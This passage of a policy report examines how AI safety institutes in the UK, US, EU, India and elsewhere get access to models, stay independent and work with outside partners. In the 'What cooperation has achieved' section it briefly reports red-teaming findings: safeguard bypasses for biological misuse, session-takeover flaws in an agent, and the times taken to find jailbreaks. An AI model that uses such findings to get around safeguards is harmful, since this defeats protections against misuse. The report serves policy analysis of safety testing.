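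About a month after that account, Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model from the institute. There is no sign that it was retaliating. The White House wanted American agencies to see new models first, which is enough to explain the decision, and in October the company and the institute published further reports on the incident side by side. But someone at another institute who knew only the order of events might conclude that candour had lost the institute its access to the model. Under a voluntary agreement, a company doesn't have to give reasons for withholding a model, so it can discourage criticism without meaning to.

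There is better evidence that companies control what gets tested. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reported that the Commons science committee had found the institute unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee wanted the government elected in 2024 to name any developer that had refused. Two years later a minister told Parliament that the institute was one of the only laboratories in the world to have "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. That is progress, but a company could count as having engaged if it offered one model and kept back another, or if it offered a model three days before launch.

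An institute may also come to see risk as the companies do. The leading developers' safety policies concentrate on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and so do most of the institutes' tests. This overlap might be a form of capture, but it might equally exist because both are right about the worst risks, or because both hire from the same small group of researchers. Better evidence would be how often an institute has used a test that the companies thought unfair, but outsiders don't have the records to count these cases.

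Pressure can also come through ministers, since a government that has partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind has a reason not to want a bad result about one of them. In early 2024, a House of Lords committee recommended stronger governance and transparency at both the institute and the science department to guard against the more general risk of regulatory capture, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

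### What cooperation has achieved

Supporters of voluntary access can point to flaws the institutes have found. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. It also said that the American institute had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a user's behalf. By combining these flaws with another attack, the testers could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said that month that the institutes had found a general method of getting dangerous questions past its filters, and that it had redesigned the filters as a result.

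In December 2025, UK AISI published evidence that safeguards are improving, although its experts had found a way through those of every system they had tested. They took about 10 minutes to find a general method of getting help with biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours to find one for another model released six months later.

The companies chose which of these stories to tell, and every story is about a flaw a company would want to fix anyway. A hole in a filter can embarrass the company, and closing it costs little. Cooperation would face a much harder test if an institute found a danger that the company could remove only by delaying a valuable product for months.

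Still, a legal right to test might not have produced the same help. Parliament can hardly oblige engineers to explain, over several calls, where they think a model is weakest, even if it obliges their company to hand the model over. Companies would send lawyers to those calls if they thought each test could lead to prosecution.

Goodwill and legal powers can coexist, however. Bank supervisors can demand almost any document from a bank, and banks still tell them about many problems informally. A legal right of access would leave most of today's cooperation in place if an institute rarely had to use it, and would let the institute get access when a company refused.

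### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

The most serious interruption to access so far came in the summer, when the Trump administration banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos models because the Commerce Department was concerned that people could get around their guardrails. The administration later restored access. In July, after these restrictions, British MPs warned that the country's scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

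In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had never before released a model without submitting it to UK AISI. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. UK AISI tested OpenAI's new model, Astra, that same week.

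On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official said the administration wanted to be sure that US systems were secure before companies shared models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". That policy is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra, unless American agencies had already finished testing it.

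It was only a request, but a company that had just been through an export ban would probably not want to risk the consequences of refusing. Anthropic appeared to have complied, and neither company would comment.

The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give the British government early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two press reports. The institute waited longer than that for Mythos 5.1, at least five weeks from the model's release if it got no access before the reversal.

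The administration's argument was reasonable. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can find them in American government systems, and it makes sense to fix those flaws before more people have the model, even friendly ones. A fixed review period would have met that concern, but the request as reported had no time limit, so British testers had to wait until the American tests were finished. The American centre was short of money and leadership, and any delay there would also have delayed the British tests. Sean Cairncross, whose office made the request, was also one of the two White House officials the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited to help manage the centre.

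Good relations with companies could not have prevented this. UK AISI had worked closely with Anthropic for almost three years, and the company stopped sharing because its own government wanted it to. The institute therefore also needs some independence from a foreign government, which no British law on appointments or budgets can give it. If access depends on the US government's approval, British officials may hesitate to publish a result that contradicts the American centre or embarrasses an American company during a trade dispute. There is no evidence that this has happened, but 17 days is long enough for everybody involved to realise that it could.

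The most direct remedy would be an agreement between the two governments. It could let American agencies test first but limit their head start to, say, ten working days, and require notice and a reason for any longer delay. The two governments could also test together, as they did in 2024, so that neither has to wait for the other.

UK AISI can also do more work that doesn't need companies' permission, such as its tests of open Chinese models. It can test released products as an ordinary customer would. But companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to break safeguards, so Parliament might have to protect testers who ignore those terms.

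Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to go further and rely less on early access. It would develop Inspect, its testing software, into an industry standard and help set the requirements that British testing firms must meet before they examine AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service would certify the firms. The institute would also do more research on neglected problems, such as how to trace what an AI agent has done. This would give it a purpose that no foreign government can take away. But an institute that helps build a domestic testing industry will also want that industry to succeed, and might hesitate to report that a firm it had encouraged does poor work.

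### A legal right to see models

MPs had begun asking about compulsory testing two days before the White House request became public. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions for developers, including whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. On 13 October the four companies answered questions about their work with UK AISI, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had told the MPs that they left over safety. The committee described the session in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

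*Guardrails for growth*, a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (Commons paper HC 689, 18 November), lists ten gaps. Two of them are the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims. The committee was right to list these separately. A right of access lets a tester examine the model, while verification means that someone outside the company checks what it says about safety. Much of what a company says concerns things that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether thieves could copy it or how the company's own staff use it before release.

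Access would also achieve more if Parliament filled some of the other gaps. The committee noted that companies have no duty to report incidents or to supply evidence of safety before release, and that the state has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Without that last power, a tester with full legal access to a model could find it dangerous and the company could still release it. The committee wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. On that view, the institute would only supply evidence for the decision.

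A year earlier, the government had shown little interest in giving the institute statutory powers. When an MP asked about this in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament). This approach lets a medical regulator check an AI tool in a hospital, but it leaves nobody to check a general model before people start using it.

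Supporters of a statute disagree about whether the testers should enforce it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for an independent arm's-length body with no regulatory role, because becoming a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes making UK AISI the regulator, with power to enforce safety standards.

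Aviation offers some support for separating the body that collects reports from the regulator. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own mistakes so that others could learn from them. Many pilots didn't trust a body that could take away their licences, and in 1976 NASA took over the handling of the reports. NASA removes the names, and the FAA promises not to use the reports to punish people except in cases such as accidents and crimes. The system still runs and has collected well over a million reports.

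An AI safety institute can copy only part of NASA's approach. NASA could promise pilots that their reports would not lead to punishment, but the point of testing a dangerous model is that somebody may act on the result, and the company will know this whichever body has the enforcement powers. Separating testing from enforcement still has some value, because testers who don't decide penalties have no stake in winning a case. A regulator or minister could order access, UK AISI could run the test, and the regulator could decide how to respond. The act should also let the institute request such an order publicly, so that a minister who wanted to avoid bad news about a favoured company would have to refuse publicly.

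A law giving the institute access to companies' models would have to say which models it covers, how long before release the institute gets them and whether the company must switch off safeguards. If the law only granted a right to "access", a company might be able to comply by letting testers use its public chatbot for an afternoon.

Such an act would still be hard to enforce. The committee pointed out that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but companies might then release their models there late or not at all. In 2024 Meta kept some of its new models out of the European Union, a much larger market than Britain, and blamed the regulatory environment. An act would help least in a case like that of September 2026, because a US company forced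 to choose between a British access order and the wishes of the US government would probably follow its own government and accept a fine or a delay in Britain.

### What the European AI Office can demand

The European Union has already legislated, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give access, which can include the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also make a developer reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the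 model.

So a company can't end an evaluation because it dislikes the questions, or reserve access for testers it likes. The office could also contract independent experts for skills it lacks.

However, these powers work best once a model is on the European market. The act largely exempts research, testing and development before that point and does not require the office to approve a model before release, so the office may have to examine models late. UK AISI has often seen models earlier, but it has no legal powers and depends on others to give it access. A country that wanted both early access and a legal right to it would have to write pre-release access into its law and keep testers good enough that companies also wanted to talk to them.

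The Commission also conducts the EU's trade negotiations with the United States. A legal power over a company is of little use if the Commission won't use it because it fears US retaliation, and the AI Office can't overrule the Commission.

### Auditors whom the companies pay

The United States has chosen outside auditors instead of compulsory access. Under the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

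| | UK AISI | European AI Office | Auditor under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | Government | The Commission | The company |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | The company |
| Whether the company can refuse | Yes | Only at the risk of a fine | Yes, by breaking a voluntary promise |
| What can follow a bad result | A warning to ministers, advice, publication | Orders, restrictions, fines | Depends on the contract and the company |

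Auditors have some advantages over a public institute. They can spend months inside a company and look at its records and security as well as its models. They also don't depend on an annual vote in Congress. But they usually lack the secret knowledge needed for some weapons tests, and the pollution audits in Gujarat showed how lenient auditors can be when companies choose and pay them.

Aircraft certification shows the risk of letting a company's employees do part of a public body's checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed over the next two years, killing 346 people. Investigators later found that the FAA had not fully understood the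 flight-control software involved in the crashes, partly because Boeing had not told it enough. Boeing knew far more about the aircraft than the regulator did, and AI developers likewise know far more about their models than anyone who examines them.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would instead put independent examiners inside the companies, modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would check that each company had the safeguards that government standards required for models as dangerous as its own. Nuclear inspectors who work at a plant every day get to know its staff, and the US nuclear regulator moves them to another site after seven years at most. In AI, where a new model can appear every few months, two years might be a better limit.

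A public institute and private auditors could also check each other. If they reach different conclusions about the same model, someone has a reason to ask why, and a company would have to influence both to suppress a finding. In a report on open models, the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended that the government encourage independent or government audits of certain closed models, and require them where it has the authority. It also wanted independent researchers to have access, in addition to the American safety institute.

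### Advice without a vote

Company engineers can help a safety institute without deciding its conclusions, as they do in American crash investigations. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees on medicines include an industry representative who can question the evidence and join the discussion but cannot vote on the committee's advice, whereas a consumer representative usually can.

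A safety institute could handle its methods in a similar way. It would publish a draft test, invite developers to say where it might mislead, and publish both their comments and its reply. A developer may well be right that a test underestimates its model because the testers gave it poor tools, or exaggerates a danger because the task is too artificial. But the institute's scientists would decide whether to change the test before they knew the results. After the test, the company could correct factual errors within a fixed number of days. It could dispute the interpretation in its own statement.

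The large developers would still have an advantage, because they can assign several people to comment on every draft, while a university group or a rights charity may have nobody to spare. Most comments will therefore come from the companies the institute tests, so it should judge comments by their reasons, not their number, and pay some outsiders to read the drafts.

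## Universities and member organisations

An organisation that comments on a draft test has some influence over a safety institute, but one that designs or runs the test has much more. Participation comes in four degrees. An organisation is informed if the institute tells it what is going on. It advises if the institute asks for its opinion but can ignore it. It does the work if it writes software, runs tests or drafts guidance for the institute. It decides if the institute can't act without its agreement. Official announcements tend to call any of these "collaboration", so the degree of participation has to be judged from the terms of the arrangement.

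Governments have mostly shared their institutes' work with outside organisations in two ways. In a partner network, which India chose, a central office assigns tasks to selected institutions and usually pays them. In a consortium, which the United States chose, a larger group of organisations joins under a common agreement, and the members usually pay their own costs.

### India's hub-and-spoke institute

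In a hub-and-spoke model, a small central office (the hub) assigns work to partner institutions (the spokes). India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced in January 2025 that the country would use this model for its institute. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes the institute as "incubated" by the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. IndiaAI, which runs the mission, is a division of the technology ministry, so the hub is no more independent of the minister than the ministry's other offices are.

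On 9 May 2025 IndiaAI invited institutions to become partners, and later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. Universities, state research bodies, government agencies, start-ups and other companies could apply, alone or jointly. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" to do the work the hub assigned. The hub would divide the work according to the partners' expertise and what they had offered to do, and could change a partner's share as needs changed. Partners would be funded through grant-in-aid, which in India means a government grant with conditions on how the recipient spends and accounts for the money.

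fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants for non-profits, summarised the detailed guidelines. A company had to be at least 51% owned by Indian citizens or people of Indian origin, and it could not be a subsidiary of a foreign corporation. This kept out the Indian branches of Google, Microsoft and the other American developers, which helps with independence from the companies whose models matter most. It did not keep out Indian developers. The seven areas of work included both AI product development and testing, so a company that builds AI products could apply to do both. The hub would have to make sure that such a partner never tested its own products or a competitor's.

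IndiaAI listed academia, start-ups, industry and government as the institute's stakeholders and left out civil society. Charities could still apply, since the rules admitted trusts and registered societies, the usual legal forms for Indian charities. But applicants needed technical expertise in AI and suitable infrastructure, and few rights groups have either, so a joint application with a university was probably their best chance.

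Under these terms, the hub decides what work the partners do. A university could propose subjects in its application, but its cell would then carry out an "assigned technical mandate".

### What India's partners have produced

Sources conflict on whether the Indian institute exists yet. When IndiaAI called for partners in May 2025, it wrote that the institute "has been established". In March 2026 New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it as already at work. ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), reporting on a minister's written answer to parliament that July, said the institute "is being established". An opinion piece on 1 October, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), treated it as something India still lacked. Six days later IndiaAI's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, spoke of its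 "formal constitution" as still to come, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

The most likely explanation is that the institute has so far been a name for a programme of research grants. The mission does not seem to have published a list of the partners it chose through the 2025 call or any work by their cells.

It does have 13 projects under the heading "Safe and Trusted AI". The ministry told the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that its first call had drawn more than 2,000 responses, from which it selected eight projects. The committee's report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), names several of the projects. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur is studying machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a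 trained model. A technical institute in Raipur is working on bias in healthcare systems. Civic Data Labs is building ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for "participatory" audits of algorithms. The only result the ministry reported was an early method from IIT Roorkee for balancing training data so that a model treats groups more evenly.

The other five projects came from a second call, which drew more than 400 proposals. A committee with members from several sectors judged the proposals, and the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) announced the winners in October 2025. The five projects cover deepfake detection, forensic analysis, bias and security testing. The company Globals ITES and a public technology institute in Dharwad are building the security tool. Digital Futures Lab and Karya, two organisations outside government and the large universities, share another project.

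Civil society does some of the paid work in India, more than in most countries. But these projects provide little evidence about the hub-and-spoke model. IndiaAI had already chosen the first eight and opened the second call when the minister announced the institute. Both rounds were ordinary grant competitions in which researchers proposed projects and a ministry picked some of them.

The budget also limits what a hub could do. The mission set aside 20.46 crore rupees (a little over $2 million) over five years for safe and trusted AI. This is about 0.2% of the mission's total budget, and a fifth of what it reserved for overheads and contingencies. Dividing the money equally among the 13 projects would give each about 1.6 crore rupees (less than $200,000) and leave nothing for the cells.

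Developing Indian benchmarks is among the first tasks in the institute's mandate. Researchers at IIT Bombay and Adobe published one in 2024 that measures social bias, including caste bias, in language models, but the institute had no part in it. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, overstated the problem when he complained to Business Standard that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date".

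### Universities as hosts and grant holders

Vatsa criticised the country's record even though his university receives money from the mission. A professor with a permanent post can usually do this more safely than a civil servant, which is one reason for a government to put safety research in universities. Three other countries have done so in different ways.

In 2024, Singapore made a university centre its national AI safety institute. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million from public funders, so Singapore had a working laboratory straight away. But the centre's researchers now do the state's testing as well as their own research, and if the two compete for time, the state's requests will probably come first because it funds the centre.

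Canada divided the research between two bodies. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers who answer questions in parliament, explains that the institute works through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, and the National Research Council, a state laboratory. CIFAR runs the part in which researchers propose their own questions, and two university professors direct it. The council takes on projects the government requests. This division is sensible because the government can turn to the council when it needs a quick answer about a particular threat. Academics don't have to become contractors and can study questions no minister has asked.

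The UK kept its institute, UK AISI, in government and gives grants to outsiders. UK AISI and the state research funder offered up to £200,000 a project for work to make society more resilient to AI. In July 2025 the institute announced the Alignment Project, with more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control. Anthropic and Amazon contributed alongside governments and foundations. A grant holder who found a serious flaw in Anthropic's methods would be criticising a funder, although this is easier when the money comes from a shared fund than from the company itself. The institute should choose projects without the companies' involvement and tell applicants so.

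Tenure protects professors from being dismissed over unwelcome findings. Peer review lets other specialists judge a paper, a task that might fall to a press office in a ministry. A laboratory with several funders can lose one and continue with a smaller team. However, much of the work in AI laboratories is done by doctoral students and researchers on short contracts, who have no tenure and are the first to lose their positions if a grant ends.

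A ministry can also write contracts that remove much of this protection. In a 2016 inquiry for the charity Sense about Science, the retired judge Stephen Sedley found that British government departments had delayed publishing awkward studies, and that only four of 24 departments kept a standard register of the research they had commissioned. Academics had done some of the delayed work, but academic freedom did not help them because the department controlled the publication date. A university should therefore refuse any contract that lets a minister hold back a paper, except for a short check for dangerous details.

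Industry money creates a similar problem. IIT Jodhpur, which runs the Indian mission's project on machine unlearning, also hosts a centre for generative AI set up with Meta. There is no sign that this has affected the project, but Meta trains models on huge amounts of data and would have an interest in what the university concludes about removing some of it. The mission's rule against foreign-owned partners keeps Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI out of the cells, but all three are still involved in the programme through agreements with the mission itself.

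Universities are least suited to secret work. Testing whether a model can help people develop weapons requires cleared staff and secure rooms, nobody can publish the results, and foreign students often can't take part. Some universities do such work at a separate site, as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology does at Lincoln Laboratory, its defence research centre. But a laboratory like that depends on government contracts and can't publish freely, so it lacks most of the independence that makes universities attractive. Universities are better suited to studying bias, manipulation or how to measure a model's abilities, where they can publish nearly everything.

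### The American consortium

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium was much larger than any of these networks. NIST called for members on 2 November 2023, the day after the government announced the institute. It wanted organisations that could contribute expertise, models, data, computing infrastructure, or space for researchers and meetings (NIST, 2023). The expertise it sought included measurement, economics and how people work with AI.

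More than 600 organisations sent letters of interest within 75 days. By February 2024 NIST had admitted over 200 of them, and membership later passed 280, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*.

Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract that Congress created in 1986 to let federal laboratories work with outsiders. Both sides can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but only the partner can contribute money. Organisations that can't legally sign such an agreement could join under a separate one, according to the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal. The law also allows commercially sensitive results from joint work to stay confidential for up to five years, which reassures companies but makes the work harder for outsiders to check.

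Members paid an annual fee of $1,000. If all 280 had paid, NIST would have received about $280,000 a year, less than 3% of the institute's budget of around $10 million, so no member could gain influence by threatening to stop paying. The staff time needed to take part cost members more than the fee. The Indian government pays its partners, but an American charity had to pay both the fee and the salary of whoever took part. The American arrangement favours companies, for which early knowledge of federal guidance is well worth a few days of staff time.

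NIST described the members as AI developers and users, academics, civil society organisations, and state and local governments, but did not say how many belonged to each group. In *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, Crouse (2024) listed Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the members. The full list also included banks, universities, small testing firms and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Crouse noticed that the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, was missing. Its absence would matter if NIST had turned it away, but it may not have applied.

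The consortium had five working groups. They covered the risks of generative AI, synthetic content such as deepfakes, tests of what models can do, safety and security, and red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Members first met in person in December 2024, ten months after the launch.

NIST chose the consortium's members, wrote the terms of the agreement, and warned applicants that it could not guarantee to use everything they submitted. Members had no vote on what NIST published. This was right for guidance on how to test AI models, because the consortium included the companies whose models would be tested. But it also left a union or a charity with no formal way to insist on a subject that NIST preferred to leave out.

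The consortium's output is hard to judge. In July 2024 NIST published a guide to managing the risks of generative AI and draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. A report on synthetic content followed in November. All three overlap with the working groups' subjects. But NIST also drew on public comments and, for the guide, on a separate working group open to anyone, so the documents might have been much the same without the consortium. Members may have gained more from knowing one another and hearing early about NIST's plans.

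### A new name and new terms

The consortium kept its original name for almost a year after the institute was renamed, but its terms changed sooner. In March 2025 the magazine Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement, which gave priority to reducing "ideological bias" and no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness among the skills NIST wanted from members.

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described this as part of the shift in approach to AI under President Trump. The consortium's work now includes supporting AI use in science and promoting American AI technology, according to *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) from ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards. Six task groups replaced the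 earlier structure. NIST tied the change to a 2025 executive order and the administration's AI Action Plan.

Existing members did not have to reapply, but MeriTalk reported that they had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope. A university that had joined to study the risks of AI therefore had to agree to promote American products or leave. In June 2026, NIST also began admitting new members about twice a year. By the autumn, its invitation described the aim as a measurement science for "super intelligence". NIST said on its application page that this wording was in line with the president's order on vocabulary.

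Much of the technical work is still useful to people who don't share the administration's aims. One task group is preparing "zero drafts", early but thorough versions of standards. NIST will pass them to private standards organisations, whose members will then revise and approve the final text. In July 2026 NIST published the first document from a related pilot project, templates for telling the public about an AI system. Anyone could comment until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

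Organisations outside government can help decide the standard that follows a zero draft, because the members of the standards organisation control it. NIST controls only its own draft. Companies usually have the most people on standards committees because the work takes years and few others can afford it. A charity that wants to influence the standard might do better to comment on the zero draft, since that takes only the time needed to write the comment.

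### Two smaller consortia

South Korea opened its institute together with a consortium of 24 organisations from industry, universities and research institutes. Unlike a group of 280, it is small enough for every member to take part in a discussion. But the government did not name civil society among the groups involved, so the consortium can more easily help the institute with its methods than with deciding whose harms to study.

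The British government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for people who work in computing. Assurance means checking whether an AI system does what its maker or owner promises. The consortium aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow through responsible use, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). When the government promised the consortium in 2025, it wanted the group to begin with a voluntary code of ethics for people who check AI systems. So the consortium is mainly about building a profession of private testers, and it does not give its members a say in what UK AISI tests.

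The table classifies these arrangements by the highest degree of participation that outsiders reach. Many members of a large consortium participate less than this, and those who only attend a workshop and read the emails are just being informed.

| Arrangement | Highest degree for outsiders | What the government keeps |
|---|---|---|
| India's 2024 consultation on its institute | Advising | The whole decision |
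| Partner cells in India | Doing the work, on paper | The tasks and the money |
| India's 13 research projects | Doing the work | The themes and the final choice |
| Singapore's university host | Doing the work, and deciding on some research | The funding and the national role |
| Canada's programme at CIFAR | Deciding on part of the research | The total budget and the council's projects |
| UK AISI's grants | Doing the work | The themes and, with its co-funders, the awards |
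| US consortium | Doing some of the work | Membership, scope and the final text |
| South Korea's consortium | Doing some of the work | The institute's programme |
| UK assurance consortium | Advising, and perhaps drafting a code | Whether to act on the advice |

No outsider in the table can decide whether an institute publishes a test result. Outsiders have real decision-making power only over research topics, in Canada and to some extent in Singapore. Giving outsiders more power isn't always better. It would be wrong for a developer whose own model is being tested, but a university may need to choose its own methods to do the work properly.

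### Are many partners harder to redirect?

The American and Indian records offer little evidence that a minister would find it harder to redirect a partner network or consortium of 50 institutions than one office. Supporters of these arrangements can argue that the minister would have to persuade or replace many people, some of whom would object in public.

In the United States, the administration changed the purpose of a consortium of more than 280 organisations by sending them an amendment. Each member had its own agreement with NIST, so the members had no collective vote on the change. There was no public mass departure, which is understandable because a member that left would have lost its early view of federal guidance, with little effect on the consortium. The size of the membership did not protect the original purpose, and it made the new one look widely supported.

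NIST could have written the agreement to require, for example, the consent of two-thirds of the members for any change of scope. Companies, universities and civil society would vote as separate groups, so that the largest group couldn't approve a change alone. An administration could still end the consortium and start another, but it would have to do so openly.

There is less evidence from India, where no minister is known to have tried to redirect the institute. The terms of the 2025 call would make redirecting it easy, since the hub can change what each partner does and one ministry pays for everything. If that ministry lost interest in bias, it could stop funding work on bias at every partner in the same year. Spreading the work over many institutions protects it only if they don't all depend on the same decision.

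India's experience suggests that a network can keep working with little government attention. The 13 projects went ahead while the institute waited for its formal constitution, because the researchers already had universities or organisations to work in. If the ministry had planned to hire them all into a new central laboratory, there might have been no projects. A network can also keep its expertise when a government closes the hub, because the professors will probably continue working on the subject if they can find other funding.

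Other funding may be less independent than it looks. A university that gets safety grants from three ministries in effect has one funder if the head of government is willing to make all three withhold the money. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard University after the university refused demands about how it was run. The grants came from several agencies and supported work unrelated to the dispute. A judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September, but the laboratories had already gone months without the money.

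Canada's arrangement should be harder for a minister to redirect, because people outside the ministry choose the questions in CIFAR's part of the programme. But it hasn't yet been tested by a minister who wanted different questions, and CIFAR gets much of its money from the government. A network would be even better protected if its grants ran for several years, fixed the subject at the start and guaranteed the right to publish. A minister who disliked the work could then refuse the next grant, but the university could finish the work already funded.

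## The case for broad dialogue with civil society and the public

Universities and consortium members join a safety institute's work because they have skills or equipment it can use. Most people affected by AI have neither. A tenant whose landlord screens applicants with an AI system can't run a test or draft a standard, so an institute that consults only technical partners will probably never hear from her.

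Supporters of wider consultation give four reasons to include civil society and the public. First, people who encounter AI's harms know things that testers don't. Second, deciding which risks are acceptable is a value judgement. Third, people have a claim to be heard on decisions that affect them, whatever their expertise. Finally, a government should find it harder to abolish or control an institute that many groups trust.

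### What people who meet the harms know

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), which draws on conversations with dozens of people who work on AI evaluations, explains why the charity objects to testing models in isolation. A small change to a product built on a model can make the model behave differently or override its safeguards, so testing the model a company submits may reveal little about the version the public gets. A product's effects also depend on who uses it and where. Testers of a cancer drug know roughly who will take it and why, but nobody knows that about a general-purpose model.

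These are good reasons to study products in use, but not necessarily to consult the public. Researchers could watch nurses work with a chatbot without asking anyone's opinion of AI, and the charity itself mainly wanted the British institute to work with sector regulators. Consultation helps earlier, when the institute is deciding which settings to study and how to make its tests realistic.

A case from outside AI shows what experts can miss at that stage. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of north-west England. Government scientists expected sheep there to be safe to sell within about three weeks, based on how caesium behaves in clay soils. But the hills are largely peat, where plants keep absorbing caesium, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, found that the scientists had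 ignored much of what the farmers knew. In one experiment, the scientists fenced sheep into small plots. The farmers had no special knowledge of caesium, but they warned that hill sheep lose condition when penned, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

Sahiba (2024), in *India's AI Safety Institute*, similarly argued that AI's harms differ between cultures, so an Indian institute has to look for them in India's own languages and communities. If a chatbot's answers in Bhojpuri are contemptuous of some castes, Bhojpuri speakers will notice, but a tester who works in English probably won't.

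The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. Hardly anyone outside a few laboratories has relevant experience, and a public meeting won't supply it.

An institute that asks everybody about harm will get a very long list. The Digital Empowerment Foundation wanted India's institute to map bias, malfunctions and invasions of privacy, as well as the resources AI consumes, its effect on the environment and unethical data mining. A few dozen researchers who tried to cover all of this would do none of it well. The institute can shorten the list by asking a narrower question, such as which two of ten possible settings it should study next year. Its scientists should still design the tests. The institute can pass other complaints to the regulators responsible for them.

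### Which risks are acceptable

Testers can estimate how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but they can't determine by testing whether one dangerous answer in 10,000 is acceptable in exchange for free advice to people who can't get a doctor's appointment.

Elected ministers should have the final say on such judgements, as they do on an institute's priorities. But they can learn almost nothing from an election about what voters think of this particular trade-off, and opinion polls record people's views before they have considered it.

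The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, tried another method in 2019. It and health researchers in Manchester organised two citizens' juries. A citizens' jury is a small group that resembles the wider population, hears and questions witnesses, and then votes. Each of these juries had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors had to choose between three AI systems for diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with patients, shortlisting job applicants and deciding which offenders could enter a rehabilitation programme. The more accurate a system was, the less it could explain its decisions.

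The jurors preferred accuracy to an explanation in the two medical cases, but valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy in the other two. They reasoned that a rejected applicant can use an explanation to do better next time or to challenge a biased decision, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment. The researchers concluded that the public may care less about explanations in healthcare than professionals often assume.

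The juries influenced policy. In 2020 the regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published guidance on explaining AI decisions. They drew on the juries and told organisations to take account of the context. The juries' answer was probably useful because the regulator had asked a narrow question that it needed to answer for a document it was already writing. Thirty-six people are too few to measure public opinion, and other juries might have voted differently, so the jurors' reasons are more valuable than their vote counts.

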